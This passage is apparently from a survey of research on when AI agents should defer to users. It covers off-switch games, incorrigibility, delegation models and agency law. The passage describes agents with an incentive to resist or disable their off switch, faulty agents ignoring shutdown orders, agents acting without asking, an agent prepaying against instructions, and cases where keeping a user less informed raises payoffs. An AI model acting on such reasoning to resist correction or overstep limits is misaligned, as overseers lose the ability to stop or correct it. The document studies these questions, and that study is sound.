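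- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which gives her U, or switches the agent off, which gives her 0.
- It can switch itself off, which also gives her 0.

If she judges without error, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for her is then worth the average of max(U, 0), and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

because choosing the better outcome case by case can't do worse on average than making the same choice in every case. If the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. This is the value of information again, since her decision reveals whether U is positive.

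The result holds however confident the agent is, but the gain from waiting shrinks quickly as its confidence grows. Suppose the agent's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with a mean of €20. If the standard deviation is €30, waiting for her decision adds €4.53 on average. If the standard deviation is €10, waiting adds about 8 cents, so even a trivial cost of asking would outweigh the gain.

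Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how to keep an agent from resisting being switched off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Their answer is to make the agent unsure what the user wants. It then has a reason to let the user switch it off, because her choice to do so is evidence that what it was doing or planning was bad. A lightning strike that shut the agent down wouldn't be evidence of that, so the agent could sensibly protect itself against lightning.

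In this model, "acting" covers both going ahead without asking and disabling the switch so that the user can't intervene. These are very different in everyday use. An agent that books a refundable room without asking, for example, leaves the user free to cancel it.

### When the user makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the user judges wrongly with probability ε, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring to her is worth

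0.6(1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4ε × 8 = 6 − 9.2ε.

Deferring is better as long as her error rate is below about 35%. More generally, if a good action gains G, a bad one loses L, and the agent's proposals are good with probability p, deferring beats acting when

ε < (1 − p)L / [pG + (1 − p)L].

| Chance that the proposal is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if her error rate is below |
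|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5 − 9ε | 44% |
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 − 9.2ε | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 − 9.6ε | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 − 9.9ε | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 − 9.98ε | 0.8% |

A more capable agent has less reason to defer because it makes fewer mistakes for the user to catch, and the user's mistaken overrides block more good actions. An agent that is certain what the user wants should defer only if the user never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has no uncertainty about its task, and nobody would want it to offer the toddler an off switch.

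The table keeps the stakes fixed, but people tend to give more capable agents more important jobs. If the loss from a bad action were 100 instead of 8, an agent whose proposals are good 95% of the time should defer to anyone with an error rate below about 34%.

People also make some kinds of mistake more often than others. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this and show that five numbers settle the agent's choice: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the user's chance of judging correctly in each of those two cases. (Two of the formulas they display contain misprints, and one of these would imply that the agent should never act alone. The proof of their main theorem is correct.)

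Whether an agent should defer depends on how carefully the user reviews its proposals as well as on how good they are. If she approves everything, deferring to her gives the same result as acting without her approval. If she wrongly rejects 3% of good proposals and catches only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate for Anthropic's testers, deferring is still better with the original payoffs of +10 and −8 as long as less than about 78% of the agent's proposals are good. Above that, her wrong rejections lose more value than her correct ones save.

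Assuming that users err at a fixed rate probably understates their judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that a user errs mostly when little is at stake. She might often choose the wrong one of two similar hotels but rarely approve a hotel in the wrong city. The more closely her approval tracks the action's actual value, the more an unsure agent gains by waiting for her decision.

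### When the agent is wrong about the user

All these calculations use the agent's own estimate of how good its proposals are. Even a capable agent can get that estimate wrong, and the error may make it less willing to listen to the user.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies an agent that receives a series of orders from a user who knows her own preferences but sometimes gives the wrong order. The agent infers her preferences from all her orders so far and does what seems best for her, even if she has just ordered something else. If its model of her is correct, this agent does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if she ever errs. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for her. Its advantage over the obedient agent is largest when she errs often, although it then learns her preferences more slowly because her orders are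 less reliable evidence.

In simulations with ten possible actions per order, agents whose models left out features the user cared about obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had obeyed blindly. Agents whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than they would have by obeying blindly.

Suppose a booking agent assumes that the user cares only about price and distance and wants both to be as low as possible. She tells it to book a hotel that is more expensive and farther away than another, because it has a lift and she has a bad knee. No weighting of price and distance could make her choice the better one, so the agent concludes that she has made a mistake and books the other hotel. The agent is confident because its model leaves out her need for a lift, and knowing more about prices and distances would not help.

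Milli and colleagues suggest that the agent obey every order for a trial period and check how many of the orders its model can explain individually. If there are too many it can't explain, the model is probably missing something, and the agent should keep obeying. With ten trial orders, an agent using this check did better than one without it when the model was missing features, and equally well when no features were missing.

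Whether the check works depends on how the agent infers the user's preferences. It works if the agent picks the preferences that would make her orders most likely and ignores its earlier beliefs. Such an agent is also at least as willing to follow a first order as any other agent that infers preferences. If the user's mistakes follow the assumed pattern, its actions don't depend on how often it believes she makes them. This is useful because an agent will seldom know the error rate that the thresholds in the table require.

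Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the trial period can't catch every mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind these models. Suppose a booking agent's software treats the refundable and non-refundable rates for a room as the same item, and the user always orders the refundable rate. The agent's predictions then match her orders perfectly, so it passes the trial, but afterward it books the non-refundable rate every time.

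Carey's main example is a programming error. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the user and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference only she knows. There is also a 10% chance that someone has put the wrong sign in the agent's code, so that it believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. An agent with this fault always takes the risky action, because nothing it could learn about her preference would make the safe one look better. In 5% of cases she therefore loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can gain in all the other cases together.

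An off switch that the agent can choose to ignore doesn't help, because a faulty agent ignores the shutdown order for the same reason it ignored the user's first order. If the agent must obey the switch, the user can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does something else. She then gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the agent can avoid the point at which she could stop it. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown also works poorly. A large reward leads even a working agent to shut down, and a reward that exactly compensates it works only if avoiding the switch has some disadvantage for the agent.

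None of this refutes the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about the user are correct. But people want an off switch for cases in which assumptions like this one fail. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one over whether an uncertain agent's disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey does. It can be either, depending on whether the agent's model is right, and a faulty agent is badly placed to judge that. Even Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should err on the side of obedience for now.

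### How long does uncertainty last?

An agent that is too sure of itself is hard to correct. Designers could try to make agents defer more by making them less sure of themselves, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

An agent's uncertainty about what the user wants can also disappear. In the off-switch game, the user's decision is the agent's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Years of the user's email would be one such source. The more the agent learns from it, the less reason its uncertainty gives it to defer.

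*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how an agent learns a user's preferences before deciding whether to defer. The user first sends the agent a set of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The agent uses them to estimate how much she would like a new recipe, then makes it, does nothing or lets her decide. If she sometimes misjudges her own preferences, an agent that is certain about them never gains by deferring. If messages carry a penalty, an agent that is certain about her preferences shouldn't defer even if she never errs, because it would learn nothing from her answer.

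In simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, how an agent learned a user's preferences affected whether it deferred to her. In each of 1,000 runs, an agent learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. An agent that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred. Agents that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was made decisions similar to one another's, even when they used rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid methods that give no measure of uncertainty, since such systems risk disabling their own off switches. This wording is strong because they count every decision not to defer as disabling the switch, even when the agent has merely not asked.

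### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far we have assumed that the user knows exactly what the action is worth to her, but an agent that has spent an hour searching usually knows things she doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that guarantee an agent will never keep running when a vigilant human would have stopped it. One condition is that the agent knows everything the human has observed.

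*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where the user and the agent each see only part of the situation. It keeps the other favourable assumptions: the user reasons without error, the agent wants what she wants, and asking is free. Even so, the best plan may be for the agent to act without asking her.

In one example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the agent knows whether its code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

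| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks "Shall I run it?" but cannot tell the user which code it has. On version 1.0, she refuses because running the code would be worth −1 on average. On version 2.0, she agrees because it would be worth +2 on average. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

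The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but she no longer blocks the legacy code that would have worked. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the agent could tell her which code it had, it could ask every time and she would always decide correctly, for an average of 2.

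The last case is an instance of a general result. If either the agent or the user knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. An agent can therefore always defer to a user who knows all that it knows, and never needs to defer to one who knows nothing extra. The same holds if one side can tell the other everything it knows, since the other can then decide.

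Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the example, version 1 of the system comes in two forms, 1.0 and 1.1, and there are two new kinds of code, A and B. If the user knows only whether she has version 1 or version 2, the agent should always ask, and the average result is 1. If she knows the exact version, her best rule is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1, which is right for code B but wrong for code A on both versions. The agent should therefore run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which raises the average to 1.33.

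Hiding information from the agent can also backfire by reducing how often it should defer to the user. In another example from the same paper, a bug-fixing assistant that can distinguish "few", "some" and "many" bugs should ask the user when there are "few" or "some". If it can't tell "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are "few".

### Why a little communication can reduce deference

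One might expect an agent to defer more if it can at least tell the user something about what it has found. Garber and colleagues show that a limited ability to communicate can have the opposite effect. The following example adapts theirs to hotels. (In their version, an agent that always asks can do equally well, so the table raises one payoff to break the tie.)

An agent has found the only vacant room in town, which is equally likely to be by the venue, by the airport or halfway between. Only the agent knows where it is. The user can't tell the agent her needs in advance, and the four possibilities in the table are equally likely. Having no room is worth 0.

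| What the user needs | Room by the venue | Room by the airport | Room halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be by the venue | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| To be by the airport | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| To be halfway | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Any room will do | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent can only ask "Shall I book it?", it should ask every time. The user agrees only if any room will do, and the average result is 2.5. If the agent can add one of two labels to its question, it should use them to distinguish the venue room from the airport room, and book the halfway room without asking. This averages 3.29, compared with 3.25 for the best plan in which it always asks. With three labels, it can describe each room exactly, so it should again ask every time, which averages 3.46.

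The agent should book the halfway room without asking, because booking it never does much harm. The agent has only two labels, and the user needs them more for the rooms that could be disastrous.

A language model can describe a hotel in as much detail as anyone could want, so communication is usually limited by what the interface shows and what the user will read, and seldom by the number of possible messages. An agent that is supposed to defer more may therefore need to give better explanations rather than more prompts.

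It also matters whether the user considers why the agent is asking. Many people would answer a prompt without wondering what the agent does in the cases it doesn't bring to them. Garber and colleagues find that giving such a user more information can make the overall result worse, so even a completely loyal agent would sometimes have a reason to keep the user less informed.

These examples prove that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. They also caution that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. For instance, the user may value being consulted, so she might not choose the plan with the highest payoff in the table.

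### Do abler models involve people selectively?

These models describe what an ideal agent would do. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models come close to this ideal. A language model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and they succeeded if either figure reached the exit within ten turns. On each turn, the language model could move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The person could ignore the suggestion.

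Li and colleagues first measured how well each model solved mazes alone. In a third of the games, the model's figure had a five-move route and the person's had a seven-move route. In another third the lengths were reversed, and in the rest both routes were five moves.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | First turn given to the person: model closer | Equal | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
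| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models kept nearly every first turn when the person had no advantage and gave up most of them when the person had one. Command R, a much weaker model from 2024, gave up more first turns than any of the others on average across the three conditions, but did so without regard to who was closer. Judging a model only by how often it involves people would therefore be misleading, since Command R was no better at recognising when the person could help.

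The evidence is thin. The only human players were four of the paper's authors, and each combination of model and condition had 40 games. The capable models' figures of roughly 80% have margins of error that extend from 50–60% to nearly 100%. With four models and one kind of maze, the study can show that ability and selectivity went together, but not that one caused the other. The instructions also called the partner a "teammate" without mentioning that it was human.

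More importantly, the people knew nothing that the models didn't. The model could see the whole maze and both figures, while the person saw only the area around her own. By Garber and colleagues' general result, a model that knows everything its partner knows never needs her judgement. Consistent with this, none of the models gave away a first turn without suggesting a direction, and they almost never did so later. They used the person because her figure was in a better place. These results don't show whether equally able models would recognise that a user knows something they can't see, such as what she wants.

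### Knowing the facts and knowing what the user wants

The probability p in the off-switch calculation depends on both how often the agent gets the facts right and how often it understands what the user wants. A hotel booking, for example, is good only if the agent does both. Suppose it gets the facts right 80% of the time and, independently, understands the user's wishes 75% of the time. Its proposals are then good 60% of the time, as in the first illustration, and it should defer if the user's error rate is below 35%.

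Even if the agent were perfect at finding facts, its proposals would be good 75% of the time, and it should still defer to the user if her error rate is below 21%. No improvement in reading timetables or comparing prices can lower that limit further. To bring it down to 4%, the agent would also have to understand her wishes 95% of the time. When a request leaves out a preference, only a superior understanding of her wishes is a reason for the agent not to ask.

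The user's error rate also depends on the kind of question. She may well be wrong about whether the last tram leaves before the conference dinner ends, but she is much less likely to be wrong about whether she minds walking. Asking her to approve a booking that depends on the tram times could therefore lead to a mistake. If the agent looks up the times and tells her, she comes closer to knowing everything the agent knows, in which case she can safely make the decision.

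A more capable agent usually knows more about the facts, and the user more about her own wishes, but there are exceptions. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, even an agent that knew exactly what she wanted might lack a fact that she has, such as that her conference has moved to another building. And an agent that has watched her make a hundred bookings may predict her choices better than she would herself when tired or in a hurry. It then has less to learn by asking, though it may still need her permission. Developers should be slow to assume that an agent has reached this point, because they can check its knowledge of her wishes only against what she says and does, with no equivalent of the timetable they could use to check its knowledge of tram times.

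## Choosing which decisions to hand over when ability and values are uncertain

The off-switch models concern a single action that an agent is about to take. A user usually has to decide earlier, before the agent has looked at any hotels, whether to let it make one booking, make all her bookings or handle everything in her inbox. Economic models of delegation cover that choice, but mostly for a principal who knows how biased her agent is. The user of an AI agent has to guess at both its aims and its ability.

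*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) divides what a user has to guess about an agent into three parts. Accuracy is how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth, value alignment is how closely its aims match the user's, and reach is the set of actions open to it, which may include some the user couldn't take. A strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. For example, many people pay a financial adviser whose fees they resent because he knows more than they do.

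### Trusting an agent with every decision

Consider first an agent that shares the user's aims exactly and differs from her only in what it believes. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she should be willing to let it make any decision at all, whatever the options, only if she totally trusts it. This means that for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_user[X | E_agent[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

If the user learned only that the agent expects X to be at least t, she would also expect X to be at least t.

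Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two states, which could be a user's conference being in the north or south hall of an exhibition centre. The user thinks the two halls are equally likely. A hotel by the right hall is worth 1 to her and a hotel by the wrong one is worth −1, so either choice is worth 0 on average. The agent gives the correct hall an 80% chance if the conference is in the north hall and a 90% chance if it is in the south hall. It books the right hotel in both cases, so delegating is worth 1.

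She can also totally trust this agent. If she learned that it expected at least 0.6 from the northern hotel, she would know the conference was in the north hall, because otherwise the agent would expect −0.8. She would then expect 1 from that hotel herself.

An agent can know far more than the user and still fail the test. Say it claims to be 99% sure of the hall but is right only 80% of the time. She should still let it choose the hotel, since she would be right only half the time. But suppose it can also prepay, which saves her €10 if it is right about the hall and costs her €90 if it is wrong. The agent expects prepaying to save her €9 on average, but if she knows its record, she would expect to lose €10.

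The requirement is stricter when the agent's aims may also differ from the user's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the user should delegate every decision only if learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would lead her to share its preferences. That is, whenever she would then prefer one option to another, the agent must prefer it too.

The proof shows that any remaining disagreement between her and the agent creates a decision she shouldn't delegate. If they would still disagree about two hotels, one can construct two plans that are identical except in the case where they disagree, when one leads to her hotel and the other to the agent's. The agent would pick the wrong plan. An agent that counts a €5 commission as its own gain therefore fails, because it will choose badly whenever the better hotel is better by less than €5, even though it chooses well between hotels that differ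 by more.

### Handing over one kind of decision

A bet on the weather shows how much easier it is to delegate a single kind of decision. The bet costs x dollars and pays $1 if it rains. The user thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The agent shares her aims and will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, but she considers it far too underconfident. She is certain that it will rain if the estimate is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%.

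| Price of the bet (x) | Average gain if the user decides | Average gain if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0.40 | 0.5 − x (she buys) | 0.5 − x (it always buys) |
| $0.40 to $0.50 | 0.5 − x (she buys) | 0.5(1 − x) (it buys only if it will rain) |
| $0.50 to $0.60 | 0 (she declines) | 0.5(1 − x) (it buys only if it will rain) |
| Above $0.60 | 0 (she declines) | 0 (it always declines) |

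She never loses by delegating bets of this kind, and at a price of 50 cents she gains 25 cents on average. But she and the agent can still disagree. If the price is 90 cents and the agent says 60%, she would want to buy but the agent would decline.

That disagreement matters only if the range of decisions widens. One example is adding a 90-cent bet that pays $1 if it wins and is refunded if the agent forecasts 40%. The bet is worth 5 cents on average to the user, because half the time it is refunded and half the time she is sure to gain 10 cents. The agent knows its own forecast and declines the bet, because it sees only a 60% chance of winning when the bet stands. With that bet among the options, the user should no longer delegate every decision.

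A user can accept some bad decisions from an agent in return for better ones elsewhere. To test whether to hand over a whole class of decisions, Herrmann and colleagues weight each gain or loss by its size and by how likely that decision is to come up, then compare how well the agent and the user do on average. An agent can easily pass this test even if its aims differ somewhat from the user's.

An agent's reach affects this comparison by changing which decisions come up. In one example, a principal faces one of three gambles at random. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and she declines the third because it would lose money, so she averages 0.67. An agent with the same beliefs and aims can also reach two more gambles, worth 2.5 and 5. If all five are equally likely, delegating averages 1.9, so she would gain even if the agent kept a fee of up to 1.23. A travel agent who can book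 discounted rooms that the public can't has the same kind of advantage.

Giving an agent greater reach can also harm the user. An agent that can negotiate on her behalf may sign a bad contract that she would never have been offered herself. If the agent in the example could also reach a sixth situation, where it did something worth −10 to her, the average would fall to about −0.08.

### When ability is uneven

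It is hard to know how an agent will do on average when it handles one task superbly and fails at another that looks much the same. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, represents tasks as points along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. Its expected squared error is zero at the points it knows and largest halfway between them. At a fraction t of the way across a gap of length X, it is

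Xt(1 − t),

which averages X/6 over the gap.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the gaps between pylons are alternately 2 and 8 metres wide, the average gap is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of her walk over the long gaps, so the gap beneath her averages 6.8 metres. A benchmark that gives each gap equal weight will therefore make an AI look more reliable than its users find it.

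In the model, delegating a task gains the user 1 − error/q, and keeping it gains her nothing. The threshold q is the expected error at which delegating stops being worthwhile. It is lower when mistakes are expensive or hard to check. With q = 1 and the same bridge, three rules give these results:

| Rule | Share of tasks delegated | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate nothing | 0% | 0 |
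| Delegate everything | 100% | −0.13 |
| Delegate where expected error is at most q | 43% | 0.24 |

The third rule covers all of each short gap and about 1.2 metres at either end of each long one. A user who can't tell the tasks apart should refuse the agent, even though it would do nearly half of them well.

Progress in AI makes the gaps smaller but leaves them uneven. With twice as many known points, the gaps would be 1 and 4 metres, and the user could delegate everything. But if she also gave the agent more important work, where she could tolerate only half as much error, she would be back to delegating 43%.

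The third rule also assumes that she knows where the agent is reliable, which she usually has to learn from experience. When mistakes are serious, Gans expects people to be cautious and delegate only where

estimated error + k × uncertainty ≤ q.

Here uncertainty is the standard deviation of the user's estimate, and a larger k means more caution. Suppose she expects an error of 0.7 when the agent books hotels in small towns, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With k = 2, the total is 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.3, so she books those hotels herself, although her best estimate is that the agent would do well enough. A few successful trials might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and the total to 0.9, but she can't run them under her rule.

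Gans calls this an abstention trap. A new version of the agent might be excellent at small towns without her ever finding out. He proves that an improvement has no effect on what she delegates until she tries a task similar enough to reveal it. Experience near the boundary helps, because a surprisingly good result in a medium-sized town will also lower her estimate for small ones. She learns faster if her tasks are all similar. The proof assumes that new versions are never worse at anything. If they can be worse, some of her reluctance is prudent.

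She could have the agent propose small-town bookings and check them herself before it pays. She would then learn how good the agent is without paying for its mistakes, though checking would take some of her attention.

### Expecting the agent to choose as people do

Users can learn where an agent is reliable more easily when there is a right answer. For matters of taste, a user has to predict what the agent would choose for her, and people do this badly, as He, Shorrer and Xia found in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026). In January 2025, they had 300 Americans make nine choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy, with real payments. The participants then predicted the average choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made in the same problems when acting for a human user. They saw the exact instructions given to GPT-4o and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10%.

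| Choice | People's own average | Their average prediction | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens staked, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens needed in 60 days to give up 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

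He and colleagues scored people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice in each problem from 0, if it matched people's own average choice, to 1, if it matched GPT-4o's. The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and even these overstate how accurate the predictions were. In the first problem, the prediction scored 0.15 even though people thought GPT-4o would stake more than they had staked themselves, and it staked much less.

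People also expected the AI to share their personal tastes. In most of the problems, for every 10 tokens a participant chose above the average, their prediction for GPT-4o was about 3.5 to 5 tokens higher. The same pattern appeared in a sharing problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. Frequent users of AI predicted no more accurately than others. A second group, who predicted other people's choices instead, projected their own tastes to a similar extent, but their average predictions were much closer to the actual choices.

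GPT-4o is now an old model, and other models at the time made very different choices. In the first sharing problem, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave away nothing and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89 tokens. The sizes of the errors in the table are therefore mainly of historical interest. Errors from assuming that an AI shares one's own tastes may last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI.

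He and colleagues use a model to work out how these mistakes affect delegation. An agent's price misses what would suit the average user by b, too high as often as too low, and this user's taste differs from the average by θ. With quadratic loss, delegating costs her b² + θ² on average. She thinks it costs

r²b² + (1 − ρ)²θ²,

where r is the share of the agent's bias that she foresees and ρ is the degree to which she assumes it shares her taste. In the experiment, the middle values were about 0.15 for r and 0.4 for ρ. If b and θ are both €20, delegating really costs her 800, but she thinks it costs 153. Suppose that finding the right price herself would cost the equivalent of 300, and that booking without any research would be worse than either. She should do the research, but she will delegate.

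A better agent can leave a user worse off if she underestimates its bias. For example, a user with average tastes may have no time for research and foresee only a fifth of the agent's bias. If she books a room at her usual price, she typically misses the best price by €10. She expects an agent that always overspends by €51 to overspend by only €10.20, so she books the room herself. If an update reduces the overspending to €49, she expects only €9.80, so she hands over the booking and pays €49 too much.

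In the model, a user with very unusual tastes may also do better than one with slightly unusual tastes, because she realises that the agent won't share her tastes. Personalisation would reduce the problem for both users, but it would remain for any preferences the agent had not learned.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

The user doesn't have to settle the agent's authority once and for all. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule by which an organisation raises or lowers it before each decision. The organisation acts on a mixture of two recommendations:

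action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

The reference comes from a process the organisation has validated independently. The AI's authority, α, ranges from 0 to 1. A mixture makes sense for amounts, such as an investment or a spending limit, but less sense for a choice between two hotels.

Before choosing α, the organisation observes the AI's recommendation, its stated confidence, its past reliability and its estimate of current conditions. It uses the estimate to update its own beliefs by Bayes' rule. For example, an investment firm might believe there is a 20% chance that the market is in crisis. If the AI's evidence points to a crisis with a weight of 70%, the firm's new probability is

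(0.7 × 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%.

Dixon then defines a measure called Belief-at-Risk as H(1 + D)C, where H is the firm's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, D is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is its expected loss. If the firm would lose 1 in a calm market and 10 in a crisis, the new evidence raises Belief-at-Risk from about 2.0 to 4.4. The rule sets α to the value with the best long-run balance of expected return against several penalties, one of which is proportional to α times Belief-at-Risk. Other things equal, the AI's authority therefore falls as Belief-at-Risk rises. A more cautious firm can increase this penalty without changing the AI.

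Dixon tested the rule on simulated markets, with 500 runs for each of four kinds of AI.

| AI's quality | Annual growth: reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's rule | Largest fall in value: AI alone | Dixon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Good at first, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
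| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

The rule protected well against a poor or failing AI, but with a perfect one it captured only a third of the available gain. Dixon also compared the rule with five simpler ones. It came first in three of four settings on a score that penalises risky delegation in much the same way as the rule does. On investment performance alone, its average rank only tied with that of a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

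In a replay of historical market data, the AI's authority rose from 0.26 to 0.76 as Dixon improved the quality of stored AI outputs, and it did not change when Dixon altered only the AI's stated confidence. Both results were intended. But the return relative to its volatility (the Sharpe ratio) fell from 1.54 to −0.08 as the evidence improved. The rule evidently responds to evidence that is better by its own criteria, but in this test, acting on that evidence did not improve risk-adjusted returns.

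### What a good record leaves out

An agent's record consists mostly of routine cases, which are weak evidence of how it will handle rare, expensive ones. Suppose an agent has made 200 bookings without a disaster. Even if 1.5% of its bookings ended in disaster, it would have about a 5% chance of such a record. If a disaster costs €2,000, the user can't comfortably rule out an expected loss of €30 per booking, which may be more than she saves by delegating. To rule out an expected loss of more than €5 per booking with the same confidence, she would need about 1,200 bookings without a disaster.

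Those bookings would also have to resemble the next one, because an agent that serves her faithfully only until a large commission is at stake will, until then, have the same record as a loyal one.

Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. They simulated a principal who learned from experience whether to delegate, and found the method reliable when payoffs varied little. Rare disasters make payoffs vary widely, so for important decisions they recommend calculating the expected value of delegating instead of relying on trial and error. But the user then needs a probability for the rare case, which she can't get from her records.

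Gans suggests that developers report how an AI performs on its worst groups of tasks as well as on average. This would help, as long as the tests include the rare cases. He also notes that when a failure would do serious damage, users can't deliberately test an agent where it is most likely to fail.

Dixon's rule comes closer to an answer because it counts the loss from a crisis even if none has happened yet. But the organisation updates its beliefs using the AI's own evidence. If the AI overlooks the danger and gives a crisis a weight of only 0.1%, the organisation's probability drops from 20% to 0.025%, and Belief-at-Risk falls from 2.0 to about 0.004. The AI would then gain authority just when it had missed the danger. Its reliability record might eventually reveal the problem, but perhaps only after a crisis. The formula also gives zero when a crisis is certain, because it multiplies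 by the uncertainty. Dixon allows that other formulas could replace it.

The user can avoid estimating the rare case by limiting the agent's reach, for example to refundable bookings under €200 a night, and keeping the other decisions herself. If the agent can then cost her at most €100, 200 bookings without a disaster are enough to show, with the same confidence as before, that the expected loss from disasters is below about €1.50 per booking.

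## Rules that fix an agent's authority in advance

A user who limits her agent to refundable rooms under €200 has to think of those limits herself. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, supplies default rules for whatever their instructions leave out. Courts developed these rules for human agents such as brokers, lawyers and company directors. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law, recognises only people, organisations and similar legal bodies as agents. The rules therefore apply to booking software only by analogy, but they show how a long-tested system deals with incomplete instructions.

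### What a human agent may assume

Express authority is what the principal tells the agent to do, such as booking a hotel for three nights. Implied authority covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an agent who is told to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable lately. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

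In the hotel case, the agent probably has implied authority to book the near hotel at its refundable rate of €210. Its authority to book the hotel by the tram is more doubtful, because twenty-five minutes is a generous reading of "close". Its authority to pay a non-refundable €510 is more doubtful still, since the user could have the same room without that risk.

The law requires only that the agent's choice be reasonable, which is a lower standard than requiring the best choice for her. If she would rather have saved the money and taken the tram, an agent that booked the near hotel has still acted within its authority, and she bears the loss.

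Apparent authority protects third parties. If a principal's own words or conduct give someone good reason to believe that the agent has her permission, the agent's promises bind her even if she has privately forbidden them. For example, a user might tell an AI agent never to prepay, but give it her card and her account on a booking site. If the agent prepays for a hotel anyway, the hotel sees an ordinary booking from her account and could probably hold her to it. She could then claim the money from a human agent who had disobeyed her, but an AI agent has no money to repay her.

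A human agent must also interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want. Kolt points out that this can mean departing from her exact words. If the conference has moved to another building, for example, "close to the venue" means close to the new one. Sometimes the agent has to ask what she meant, although legal scholars recognise that questions burden the principal and can defeat the purpose of delegating. The agent may not exploit a vague instruction for personal gain, and so can't treat the tram hotel as "close" just because it pays a commission.

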